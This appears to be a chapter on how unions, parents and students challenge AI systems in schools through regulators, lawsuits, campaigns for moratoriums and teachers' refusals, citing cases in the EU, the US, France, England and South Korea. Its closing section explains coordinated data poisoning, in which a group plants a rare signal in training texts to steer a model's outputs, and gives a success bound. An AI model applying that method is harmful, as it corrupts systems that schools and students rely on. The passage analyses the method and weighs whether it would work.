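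A union can already complain to a regulator about emotion recognition in schools. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Unless an exception applied, a camera system that flags pupils who look bored would break this rule, and so would software that infers from a teacher's voice whether she is stressed. Most of the Act's rules that matter to schools don't apply until December 2027, so a union can't yet complain that a scoring system lacks the required human oversight.

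The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. The ban would not cover a chatbot that guesses a pupil's mood from the words she types. It also would not cover software that tracks a student's eyes in an online exam to see whether she is reading hidden notes, as long as the software doesn't infer how she feels.

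An authority can order a company to change a banned system or take it off the market. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though countries may exempt public bodies from them. The fines have applied since August 2025, but many countries missed that month's deadline for appointing their authorities, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no published fine or order against a school under the ban.

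### Complaints in the United States

American parents and teachers can complain to several agencies, none of which covers the whole problem.

| Agency | Who can complain | Whom it can act against | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Anyone | Vendors, but generally not public schools | Changes to a product, deletion of data, sometimes penalties |
| Education Department, student privacy office | Parents, or students from 18 or in college, within 180 days | Schools that get federal money; it can also cut off a vendor's access to records | Usually a promise to comply |
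| Education Department, Office for Civil Rights | Anyone, also for someone else, normally within 180 days | Schools and colleges that get federal money | An agreement that can cover a whole district |
| State attorney general | Anyone | Mostly companies | Settlements, penalties and court orders |

The FTC has probably gone furthest in acting on the technology itself. In 2023 it accused Edmodo, an online classroom platform, of collecting children's data without proper consent and using it for advertising. The resulting order banned the company from making pupils hand over more data than an activity needed. Edmodo also had to delete any models or algorithms it had built with unlawfully collected data, a remedy that the AFT's agreement with Microsoft doesn't provide. But the company had closed its American service during the investigation, and the FTC suspended the $6 million penalty because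 Edmodo couldn't afford it.

The Office for Civil Rights in the US Department of Education looks like the best place to complain about an essay scorer that marks down English learners. It enforces the federal ban on discrimination by race and national origin, and a union or a neighbour could file on the students' behalf. This route became weaker in 2025. In March the department announced that it would close seven of the office's twelve regional branches. In April an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than others. An essay scorer's bias would usually be of this kind because it is unintended.

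The complainant usually can't make any of these agencies act. The FTC uses complaints to spot patterns and choose its cases, and doesn't resolve individual ones. The Education Department does assess complaints about schools, but it can dismiss them, and its ultimate sanction of withdrawing federal money is so drastic that it rarely carries it out. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An Austrian pupil whose complaint gets no answer for three months can go to court over the silence, whereas an American parent generally has to hope that her complaint fits the agency's priorities. (In some cases she can sue the school or the vendor directly.)

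State attorneys general can also choose which complaints to pursue, but there are more of them, and most are elected. In November 2025, the attorneys general of California, Connecticut and New York reached a $5.1 million settlement with Illuminate Education, a school software company, over a breach that exposed millions of students' data. A parent group that brings an attorney general fifty documented cases from several districts, along with the vendor's written promises, has a better chance of getting action than one parent reporting a suspicious grade.

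## Lawsuits

A parent who files a valid lawsuit can make the school or the vendor answer her, because a judge, unlike a state attorney general, can't set her case aside on the grounds that others matter more. But she has to bring the case herself, and most of the evidence she needs to win is in the other side's files.

### What a claimant needs

A parent who wants a court to stop her district from using the essay scorer first needs standing. In US federal courts, this means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. A past injury is enough for damages, but to get an *injunction* (a court order to do something or stop doing it), she must show that the scorer still threatens her child. A union or parents' association can usually sue on its members' behalf if at least one of them could have sued alone.

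She also needs a legal ground, and "the software marks badly" isn't one.

| Ground | What the claimant has to show | Whom she can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Due process | The school threatens something the law protects, such as a job contract, without a fair chance to contest the reasons | US public schools and universities |
| Arbitrariness | An official decision has no sound basis in reason or fact | Public bodies |
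| Search and speech | The school searched her unreasonably or interfered with what she may write | US public schools and universities |
| Data protection | The organisation had no lawful basis for using her data | Schools and companies under the GDPR |
| Lack of authority | The body that adopted the system had no power to do so | Public bodies |
| Privacy and consumer law | A company collected data or sold a product in a way the law forbids | Companies |

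Evidence is often the hardest thing for a claimant to get. *Discovery* helps a great deal, because it lets each side demand documents and question the other's witnesses under oath. But in American courts a claimant normally gets discovery only after a judge has refused to dismiss her case, so she has to make a plausible claim about the scorer before she can see how it works.

American claimants usually pay their own lawyers even if they win. Federal civil rights law makes an exception for people who successfully sue public bodies over constitutional rights, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025). Claimants who have won only a temporary order cannot recover their legal fees if the defendant then changes its policy and the case ends. If a district switched off the scorer a week after losing a preliminary hearing, the parents would get what they wanted but still have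 to pay a large legal bill.

### Scores that nobody could check

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids public bodies from taking a person's life, liberty or property without *due process*, which means at least a fair chance to contest the reasons. A public school teacher's contract counts as property while it lasts.

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many teachers with *value-added* scores, which are supposed to measure how much a teacher contributes to her students' test results. Software from SAS compared the growth in her students' scores with the statewide average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). A result below −2 put her in the lowest of five categories. With a standard error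 of 1.5 points, for example, a teacher whose students' growth was 2.9 points short of the average would get −1.93 and be rated "below", while a teacher whose students were 3.1 points short would get −2.07 and be rated "well below".

In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. By 2013–14 it was removing a quarter of them each year.

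The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union with more than 6,100 members, sued in 2014 with nine teachers. They asked the court to ban using the scores to end contracts and did not seek damages. This made standing easier to establish, because they only had to show a realistic threat to their jobs.

Judge Stephen Smith found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them, although he had far more access than any teacher would get. The district had also told teachers that it wouldn't correct a mistaken score, because it would then have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

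Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples had been destroyed. The Houston teachers similarly couldn't recalculate their scores. The district replied that due process didn't entitle anyone to a company's trade secrets. Smith agreed, but concluded that the district had to drop the policy if it couldn't work without trade secrets.

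The teachers lost on every other ground. They argued that the scores were so biased and unstable that using them was irrational, but Smith answered that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Due process therefore entitled the teachers to check that their scores had been calculated correctly, but not to be judged by a good measure of teaching. Someone who challenges an AI rating on due process grounds should probably focus more on showing that nobody outside the company can verify the rating than on proving it inaccurate. Showing this may be easier with a language model than it was with SAS's statistics, because a model can give the same essay different marks on different days, and the vendor may have retired the version that produced the disputed mark.

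The ruling only allowed the due process claim to go to trial. The two sides settled that October, and AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement* gives the terms. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they can't independently test or challenge. It also agreed to set up a panel that includes faculty members to make recommendations on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. It could still use the scores for other purposes.

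*Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced the company by the time of the settlement. The lawsuit may have influenced the decision to end the contract, though the district told the court it was still considering value-added models, including SAS's. The settlement was useful because it covered whatever the district bought next.

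Students would find this ground harder to use. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that public schools must give students notice and some kind of hearing before suspending them. But judges usually defer to schools on academic questions, and one low essay mark rarely deprives a student of anything the Constitution treats as property. Private schools don't have to follow the Fourteenth Amendment.

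### A score that fell from 14 to 1

Sheri Lederman taught fourth grade in Great Neck, New York. For 2012–13 the state gave her a growth score of 14 out of 20, or "effective". For 2013–14 it gave her 1 out of 20, or "ineffective", though her students had done about as well as the previous class. In the second year, 61.1% met the state standard in English and 72.2% in mathematics, compared with 68.75% in each subject the year before. The state average was 31%.

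The state didn't offer her an appeal, but New York law lets people ask a court to set aside an official decision that is *arbitrary and capricious*, meaning that it has no sound basis in reason or the facts. The state pointed out that she hadn't lost her job or any pay. That might have ended the case in Houston, but the New York judge held that she had standing to challenge the score itself.

*Matter of Lederman v King* (2016), a decision of the Supreme Court, Albany County (a trial court), describes how the model scored Lederman on one of her best students. The child had scored 394 in mathematics in third grade, and the model predicted 399 for fourth grade. The child got 377, with 64 answers right and two wrong. For that result, she received 27 points out of 100.

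An assistant commissioner in the state's education department replied in an affidavit that the teacher was confusing achievement with growth. A class can be far above average and still improve less than similar classes elsewhere. Judge Roger McDonough accepted the distinction, but the state couldn't explain why her score had fallen 13 points in a year when her students were so similar to the previous year's. It also had no good justification for the system's curve, which put 7% of teachers in the lowest category every year, however well the state's students did. McDonough called the curve the most telling problem and set her score aside.

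He didn't rule on the model because her wider claim had become *moot*, meaning that a ruling would no longer have any practical effect. While the case was pending, the state had suspended the use of the scores in employment decisions for four years, promised a new model and created an appeal procedure. Education Week wrote that this was probably the first time a court had sided with a teacher over these evaluation methods, but that the decision was narrow. Her rating for the next year had returned to "effective" before the decision.

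Few teachers could bring a case like hers. Her husband was her lawyer, and she had affidavits from seven experts, including professors at Stanford and Columbia, according to a Washington Post column that the Boston Teachers Union reposted.

### Room scans and monitored accounts

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by public bodies, including state universities. Aaron Ogletree studied chemistry at Cleveland State University in Ohio during the pandemic. In January 2021 he objected to a syllabus rule that let proctors ask students to show their surroundings, and the professor removed it. Two hours before a test that February, the testing office told him that it would check his surroundings after all. He replied that confidential tax documents were lying around his bedroom, the only room in the house suitable for the test.

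A proctor then asked him to scan the room with his camera, and he did so in less than a minute. Other students could see the scan, and the university's vendor kept the recording. The request came from a person, but the two AI proctoring programs the university offered, Respondus and Honorlock, also prompted students to scan their rooms.

In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio held that the room scan was an unreasonable search. The university argued that room scans were standard practice and that no other student had complained. Judge J. Philip Calabrese answered that a common practice can still intrude on the home. He accepted that the university had a legitimate interest in preventing cheating, but it had little evidence that the scans worked. It also left them to each instructor's discretion, and many instructors didn't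 use them, which made them harder to justify as necessary.

Ogletree wanted an order that protected every student, but Judge Calabrese's order covered only him. Before scanning his room, the university had to offer him a reasonable alternative or get his express consent. The judge noted that the Eleventh Amendment, which shields states from many lawsuits, barred damages. Benne reports in *The Constitution and Online Exams* that the decision later lost its force for procedural reasons. However, the university told the court that it had changed its policy on room scans after the judge's first opinion, so the case may still have helped other students.

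A case from Lawrence, Kansas, concerns continuous monitoring and adds a free speech claim. In 2023 the Lawrence school district paid $162,000 for Gaggle, software that uses AI to search students' Google accounts for signs of danger. It flagged work by art and journalism students. After months of negotiation with editors of The Budget, the high school newspaper, administrators agreed to exempt student journalists, but the students say the district never honoured the exemption. Their lawyer sent a demand letter in May 2024, and the school board renewed the contract in July, according to The Budget (2025).

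Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district over its use of Gaggle in August 2025. The district then told the court that it had stopped using Gaggle and asked the judge to dismiss many of the claims. It had switched to ManagedMethods, a similar product, without an announcement or a board vote. In April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil refused to let the switch end the case because the district had "not ceased or altered" the behaviour the students were challenging, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. If switching vendors were enough to end a case, a district could avoid judgment over its software by changing vendors every few years.

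Vratil did drop the school board and two administrators from the case. She also dismissed the claims of students who had graduated, because the district no longer monitors them. The *Memorandum and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2025) lists only two of the nine plaintiffs as minors suing through their parents. A group that expects a long case should therefore include some younger students.

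So far the students have won only on public records. Student journalists asked for the documents about the switch, and the district took months to respond. The judge called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing", according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. In July 2026 she ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees, about 70% of what it had paid for Gaggle. A jury trial on the monitoring itself is due in January 2027, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026).

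### Facial recognition in two French high schools

In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, in southern France, voted to test facial recognition at the entrances of two high schools in Marseille and Nice. The civil liberties groups La Quadrature du Net and the Human Rights League asked Marseille's administrative court to annul the vote. Local branches of the teachers' union CGT Éduc'action and the parents' federation FCPE joined them.

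The court annulled the decision on 27 February 2020 (case 1901249). It held that the region had no authority to start the trial, because French law makes regions responsible for high school buildings but leaves the supervision of pupils to the schools. It also found that the plan broke the GDPR, which allows biometric identification only under narrow exceptions. The region planned to rely on signed consent forms, but the court found that these were not enough to guarantee free consent, since pupils are under the school's authority.

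The region also hadn't shown that checking badges would fail to keep the schools secure. The Amsterdam student councils, by contrast, lost their case over proctoring software partly because they couldn't name an exam with a workable alternative. A case is much easier to win when the other side has to prove that the simpler method doesn't work.

The trial never went ahead, so the case protected every pupil at both schools without any of them having to sue. French administrative courts let associations and unions challenge a decision that affects the interests they exist to defend. Claimants normally have only two months after the decision is published, so parents who discover the essay scorer a year after the vote would be too late for this kind of claim. The ruling on authority alone would not stop a different public body from adopting the same plan, but the ruling on consent would make that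 harder for a school.

### Laws that give students no claim of their own

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the best-known American law on student data, wouldn't have helped the students in Kansas. It restricts what schools may disclose from a student's records, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students can't sue under it.

The student in that case wanted to become a teacher. A university official overheard a conversation about alleged sexual misconduct and passed the allegation to the state office that certified teachers. The student sued, and a jury awarded him $1,155,000, including $450,000 for breaking the records law. He had relied on section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue officials who violate their federal rights.

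The Court reversed that part of the award by seven votes to two. It held that Congress has to create an individual right in clear terms before anyone can enforce it through section 1983. The records law bars the Secretary of Education from funding schools that have a "policy or practice" of releasing records improperly. The majority read this as an instruction to the government about its spending, concerning how a school generally behaves, not what happened to one student. Congress had also set up an office to handle complaints, which suggested to the majority that it didn't want judges to do so.

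Justice Stevens dissented, pointing out that the statute refers repeatedly to the "rights" of parents and students. A parent who reads it today could easily assume, wrongly, that she can enforce those rights. But the rest of the jury's award rested on state law, including defamation and breach of contract, and the Court's ruling on the federal statute did not affect those claims. State law is therefore the first place for a student to look if her school leaks her records.

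Congress also left enforcement of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act to the FTC and the states. The GDPR, by contrast, lets European students sue a school or company directly and claim compensation, although the Court of Justice held in 2023 that they must prove actual harm as well as a breach.

### Families against vendors

American families can't sue under either federal privacy law, so they mostly use state laws on privacy, wiretapping and unfair business practices. A federal appeals court made this easier in *Jones v. Google* (2022), a case about YouTube. It held that the children's privacy act doesn't prevent families from suing under state laws that forbid the same conduct.

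Three proposed class actions in California test whether a school can consent on behalf of parents. In *Cherkin v. PowerSchool*, filed in 2024, a mother from Seattle says that PowerSchool, whose software holds records on tens of millions of students, collects and profits from their data without parents' permission. *Shanahan v. IXL Learning*, also filed in 2024, makes similar claims against IXL, which sells practice exercises. In *Schwarz v. Google*, filed in 2025, parents allege that Google tracks children through the products their schools give them.

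The companies' main defence is that the schools consented. IXL also argued that parents had to take their claims to private arbitration because the districts had accepted its terms of service on their behalf. A federal judge rejected that argument in November 2024. Even if a school can approve a maths program for a child, it doesn't follow that the school can waive her family's right to go to court. In 2025 a judge also allowed the PowerSchool case to continue. None of the three cases appears to have produced a final judgment on consent.

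The companies' practical argument is that if every family had to agree first, a teacher couldn't use an online exercise until thirty forms came back, and children whose parents never answer letters would miss the lesson. The parents reply that a school can agree only to what the school needs. In their view, it can let IXL record which fractions a child gets wrong, but it can't let the company use that record to develop or sell something else. The parents' view seems better, and it fits the FTC's guidance that schools may consent only to educational uses. It also means the cases will depend heavily on discovery, because the families have to find out what the companies do with the data.

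In a newer case, about AI itself, parents from eight states sued Google on 1 December 2026 in a federal court in Marshall, Texas. They allege that Gemini, Google's AI model, endangers children's learning and emotional development. They want the court to make Google remove Gemini from its education products, or else let schools and parents control whether students use it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026). They aren't asking for damages, according to News 12 Westchester's *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026).

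Google had announced in November that it would turn off AI tools by default for school accounts. But the change also turned off Google Search, and a school that turns Search back on has to accept its AI features. Google will probably argue that any harm results from the schools' choices. The parents can reply that schools have little choice if avoiding the AI features means giving up Google Search. The parents' second request may be easier for a judge to grant than the first, because it would only require Google to separate two products it chose to combine.

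The case is a few days old, and Google has not yet answered it in court. If the parents won, they would change the product for schools across the country, which no school board could do. ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) describes the case as a class action, which affects whom a court order could protect. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't issue injunctions that protect people beyond those who sued. If a court certifies a class, all its members become part of the case, so an order can cover them too.

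### What courts order

Judges seem most comfortable cancelling a particular decision. McDonough struck out one teacher's score, and Calabrese protected one student's bedroom. Neither redesigned anything, and McDonough wrote that he lacked the educational background and the time to propose a replacement for the state's model. The Marseille court also only cancelled a decision, but that decision had created the system, so the ruling cancelled the system too.

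The money from these lawsuits has mostly gone to lawyers. The claimants in Houston didn't ask for damages, and those in Ohio couldn't get them. Families suing vendors over data are more likely to be compensated, because companies don't have the immunity that states have, but a class settlement spread over millions of children may come to only a few dollars each. A company might find such a settlement cheaper than changing its product.

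Institutions often changed their systems while a case was still running. Houston dropped its vendor, New York suspended its scores, and Cleveland State rewrote its rules on room scans in response to the judge's first opinion. It is less clear how much the lawsuits contributed to the changes in Houston and New York, particularly in New York, where test-based ratings faced wide opposition. Relying on such changes is risky. In Lawrence, the district replaced one monitoring program with another and then cited the switch as a reason to end the case.

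These are a few well-known cases, and claimants who lost early or ran out of money are harder to find. Still, parents who want the essay scorer removed would do better to challenge the board's decision to adopt it than their child's mark. They should sue as an association or a class, and include children who will still be at school in four years. If the district offers to settle, they should ask for terms like Houston's, which describe the forbidden practice without naming the product.

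## Public campaigns, refusal and moratoriums

On 2 September 2026, New York City banned student-facing generative AI for nearly 600,000 students, although no court, contract or council had given parents a veto over AI in their children's classrooms. Five months earlier, the city had published a draft policy that left most student use to teachers' judgement. The ban is a *moratorium*, a temporary halt to the use or purchase of a kind of AI system. *Student-facing* means that students use the AI themselves, so the ban doesn't cover a program that only helps a teacher plan lessons.

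People without a legal right can get a result like this if they make it hard for someone with formal power to leave a system alone. A mayor may lose allies, or a district's teachers may refuse to do the work its software depends on. Campaigners therefore have to identify who holds that power. For the essay scorer, the superintendent or the school board is a better target than the vendor, which may not care much what forty parents in one district think.

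### New York City, March to September

In New York, the mayor controls the school system and chooses its chancellor. The campaign began before the current mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office. In the petition *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Haimson asked Mamdani, then mayor-elect, for two years without new contracts for AI products and for a pause on AI that students already used or that mined their data.

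New York City Public Schools (2026) released draft guidance on 24 March that used traffic-light colours to mark levels of risk. It recommended that staff use AI for brainstorming, scheduling and first drafts of routine messages, and prohibited AI for grading, counselling and monitoring behaviour. It covered students' own use only briefly and marked it yellow. The public had 45 days to comment.

In mid-April protesters who wanted the mayor to overrule his chancellor, Kamar Samuels, brought more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall (Bamberger, *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*). Some were the mayor's political allies (Touré, 2026, *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools*), which probably made them harder to ignore. Later that month the city shelved plans for an AI-focused high school, though AI wasn't the only problem with the school. Gregory Faulkner, who chairs the panel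 that votes on the department's contracts, would have opposed it because of its selective admissions, according to the Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026).

More than 100 people testified at the panel's meeting on 29 April, which lasted nearly seven hours. Most opposed any AI in classrooms, though little on the agenda concerned AI. The panel voted on three educational technology contracts and rejected one, which was for software for young children. It approved a $500,000 contract with the test-preparation company Kaplan, despite complaints about a recent data breach, according to Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC*. The meeting also changed the position of Naveed Hasan, the panel member with the most technical knowledge, who had supported the AI high school and now backed a two-year moratorium.

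The city had received more than 6,000 comments by the time the comment period closed on 8 May. Samuels conceded later that month that "we missed the mark". Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he first assumed families were afraid of AI, then realised that they were angry and didn't trust the institutions or companies involved.

In early June, 29 of the 51 City Council members signed a letter asking the mayor and chancellor to pause generative AI immediately. Bamberger notes in *Slow down AI rollout in NYC public schools* that the signers ranged from democratic socialists to a Republican. The council doesn't run the schools, but it approves the city's budget and can question officials in public. At its hearing that month, officials struggled to say how many schools used AI products and announced that the final guidance would be late.

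On 6 July Samuels asked principals to stop buying educational software until the guidance was ready, except for services that were legally required or that schools needed in order to open. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) quotes a Manhattan principal who had already built a budget and planned extra teaching around particular programs. Many schools must reorder software every year, even programs they have long used, so the pause could affect far more than AI.

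The final policy, for the 2026–27 school year, came eight days before classes began. NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) and the department's own guidance set out who may use what:

| Who | What the policy allows |
|---|---|
| Students from 2-K (classes for two-year-olds) through eighth grade | No student-facing generative AI |
| High school students | Two 45-minute lessons about AI a year, supervised use in career courses, and five pilots |
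| Students with disabilities | Assistive technology, such as eye-tracking software for typing |
| Students learning English | Tools they need, such as a translation app |
| All students | No companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship |
| Teachers | AI for planning and routine tasks, but not for grading or decisions about students |

The pilots use Quill for close reading, Edia for mathematics, and Brisk Teaching, Playlab and Intel AI-Ready Schools for various subjects. Edia coaches students through a problem for about 20 minutes a week and asks them to explain their reasoning. A student may join only one pilot, and a school may enter at most five classes. The city capped the pilots at 50,000 students, which it described as about 5% of its enrolment. Chalkbeat puts it at roughly 17% of high school students, a more useful figure because younger students can't take part.

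The campaigners had asked for two years and no pilots. At the press conference, Mamdani said he wanted to review the results after one year and might then extend or amend the policy (transcript in NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). Parents changed the rule without gaining an enforceable say in the next one. A new coalition that includes parents, students and teachers will report in April 2027, but New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* gives it only the power to recommend.

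"Parents forced this," writes Hidalgo (2026) in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*. At the announcement, a council member told parents that they had filled officials' inboxes and government had listened. The chancellor's admission in May is better evidence, since politicians often credit voters for their decisions. He had begun the year thinking that AI was here and schools had to figure it out, but changed his position after months of hostile feedback. Hidalgo goes too far in claiming that the March guidelines restricted nothing, since they already prohibited AI grading. The campaign was also lucky in its timing, because the mayor was new and the state had recently banned phones in schools, a policy that several officials cited as a success.

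On 27 May the AFT, a national teachers' union, called for an end to student-facing AI in elementary schools and to companion chatbots for students under 16. Sparks (2026), in *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*, reports that the union also wanted no screens below third grade without a compelling reason, such as a disability. Older students would use AI only under a teacher's supervision. New York's moratorium goes further than the union's plan by including middle schools.

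### Los Angeles and later campaigns

The Los Angeles campaign was initially about screens in general. Carrillo (2026) reports in *Several states — and the LA public schools — are setting limits* that Lila Byock's son was once penalised for not having his school iPad in a PE class. She asked why the school relied so heavily on digital learning, got no good answer, and formed a group called Schools Beyond Screens. Its members spoke at board meetings, posted on social media and met administrators privately, according to Spotlight PA (2026). In June 2026 the school board voted unanimously to limit screen time, but it set no limits on AI, which it left to a new committee.

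When the committee first met, on 2 September, administrators revealed that they had already blocked generative AI on district devices for the school year. The block affects about 378,000 students of all ages. Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the screen-time vote. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium had to rewrite their speeches to give thanks instead. Board member Nick Melvoin didn't object to the halt but was uncomfortable that the board hadn't authorised it.

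Administrators who can impose a halt without a vote can also lift it without one. Los Angeles and New York have both dropped restrictions before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York did so in January 2023, but both had softened their positions by that August, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. The current Los Angeles halt covers only district devices and accounts. Dale, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, found no rule against doing schoolwork with AI on a personal device.

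Google has since made the halt harder to keep by announcing that schools can't have its search engine without its AI features. Los Angeles said it was reviewing the announcement (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*). Parents can't match this pressure, because the district could lose a search engine that its teachers use every day.

Campaigns elsewhere have not yet won a ban:

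- In Anne Arundel County, Maryland, parents and teachers urged the school board to restrict AI. The draft policy it discussed in October tells the district to set conditions and limits on students' use, according to Calefati (2026), in *Anne Arundel parents, teachers urge school board to restrict AI*. That would leave the important choices to administrators.
- In Baltimore, members of Schools Beyond Screens hope to change the school system's technology policy, Lora (2026) reports in *Baltimore parents, teachers join national push to ban AI in schools*.
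- In Chicago, campaigners asked candidates for the school board to pledge a three-year moratorium before the November election, and Walker (2026), in *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, describes candidates lining up to sign. A pledge gives campaigners something to quote at a new board member, but nobody can enforce it.

### Two national reversals

In 2020 the British government cancelled England's school exams because of COVID-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a statistical formula to award A-levels, the grades that decide most university places. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in every subject. For larger classes, the formula did not use the predictions. It calculated a spread of grades from the school's earlier results, adjusted it for the current students' past attainment, and assigned the grades in rank order. A brilliant student at a school that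 had never had an A* in physics could therefore miss one because of earlier students' results. Students in very small classes received the grades their teachers had predicted, which helped private schools.

When results came out on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades in England, roughly 280,000, were lower than teachers had predicted. Students protested outside the Department for Education, some chanting against "the algorithm". On 17 August Ofqual and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, abandoned the formula. A-level students and younger students awaiting GCSE results that week got either their teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

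The government was under other pressure besides the protests. Scotland had reversed about 125,000 lowered results six days earlier, which made the English ones hard to defend. Lawyers were preparing court challenges, government MPs were hearing from angry parents, and universities were quickly filling their places. Williamson could relieve this pressure with one announcement. But the reversal left universities with far more students qualified for popular courses than they had planned for.

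South Korea's reversal on AI textbooks took more than a year. The education ministry planned to introduce the books, which adjust exercises to each pupil, in mathematics, English and computing from March 2025. Teachers' unions objected, and more than 50,000 people signed a petition in 2024, enough to send it to a committee of the National Assembly. The Assembly voted that December to strip the books of textbook status, but the acting president vetoed the bill. The ministry then let schools decide whether to use the books in the first year, and about 4,100 schools, roughly a third, adopted them.

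The opposition party that had backed the bill won the presidency in June 2025, and the Assembly passed a new version on 4 August. The law reclassified the books as supplementary material, which schools may buy but don't have to use. By October, about half of the schools that had adopted the books had dropped them, according to the news site Rest of World. Publishers that had spent heavily on development lost many of their customers.

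In England everyone saw the harm on the same morning, results day, and it came with a deadline. The essay scorer's low marks arrive a few at a time, and students who are learning English may never compare them. Campaigners would have to collect the marks and publish them together to make the harm as visible as it was in England. South Korea's campaigners waited longer, but the Assembly would have to pass another law to restore the books' status. New York's parents may have to campaign again next summer.

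### Refusing to use a tool

Teachers can also make a system harder to run by refusing to use it. In January 2013, teachers at Garfield High School in Seattle refused to give their students the MAP, a computerised test that they thought didn't match what they taught. The superintendent threatened to suspend them for up to ten days without pay. Administrators tried to run the test themselves, but many students stayed away or had letters from their parents opting them out. The district suspended nobody, and in May it let high schools drop the test. A teacher who refused to use the essay scorer would face much the same threat, though the Garfield case didn't involve AI.

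A teacher who refused on her own to use an AI scorer would have little legal protection. American arbitrators generally expect an employee to obey an instruction first and file a grievance afterwards, unless obeying would be illegal or dangerous. That exception could cover an order to upload student work to a tool that the district hasn't approved under privacy law, but not a refusal based only on the teacher's belief that the scorer marks badly. A union contract that requires "just cause" for discipline would at least make the district defend the punishment before an arbitrator.

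People who refuse as a group are safer than those who refuse alone, but they may break a strike ban. New York's law on public employees counts a concerted slowdown as a strike, and employees lose two days' pay for each day they take part. In Britain, a union can ballot its members on "action short of a strike", such as refusing to use one piece of software. The law then protects members from dismissal for taking part, but the employer may withhold pay.

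Speaking out is safer than refusing. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the US Supreme Court protected a teacher who criticised his school board in a letter to a newspaper. *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) limits this protection to people speaking as citizens, so a teacher is better protected when she speaks to parents at a board meeting than when she writes a report her job requires.

Many teachers can refuse more quietly by marking by hand, if their district offers the AI scorer without requiring it. If only a tenth of teachers have ever logged in by spring, a board member has a good reason to vote against renewing the licence. Teachers in New York City don't need to refuse to let AI grade for them, because policy there already forbids it.

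### Changing what a system learns

Users might also influence a system through the data it learns from. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how many people this would take. Suppose a share α of the people whose texts train a system agree to add an unusual *signal*, such as a rare character, and to pair it with the result they want. They succeed when the trained system gives that result to a text containing the signal. If the company trains the best possible model on everyone's data, the chance of success is at least

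1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary texts that already contain the signal. Δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much more likely those texts are to get some other result than the one the group wants. If one ordinary text in 1,000 contains the signal and Δ is 1, the worst case, a group made up of 1% of users succeeds at least 90% of the time. A smaller group can do as well if the signal is rarer. The researchers also trained a language model more than 2,000 times on tens of thousands of freelancers' CVs, and the results closely followed the theory.

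The result is impressive, but it fits a school badly. The 140 students in the teacher's classes might supply 0.014% of a million training essays. For the same 90% guarantee, they would need a signal that occurs in fewer than about one essay in 70,000. They also control only their essays and not the marks, so they can't pair the signal with a 6, and the paper's guarantee for this case is weaker. If the plan worked, the scorer would give high marks to essays with an odd character but still mark down English learners who didn't know the trick. The school could also reasonably call using the trick cheating.

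Teachers are better placed because they can overrule marks. If the vendor retrained the scorer on their corrections, teachers across a large district could change how it scores by carefully re-marking English learners' essays, without deception. But the vendor might not do so. The training bans that unions have negotiated with Microsoft and Anthropic cover teachers' data as well as students', so a district that wins this protection also gives up the chance to influence the model through its data.

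### Whose campaign, and whose tools

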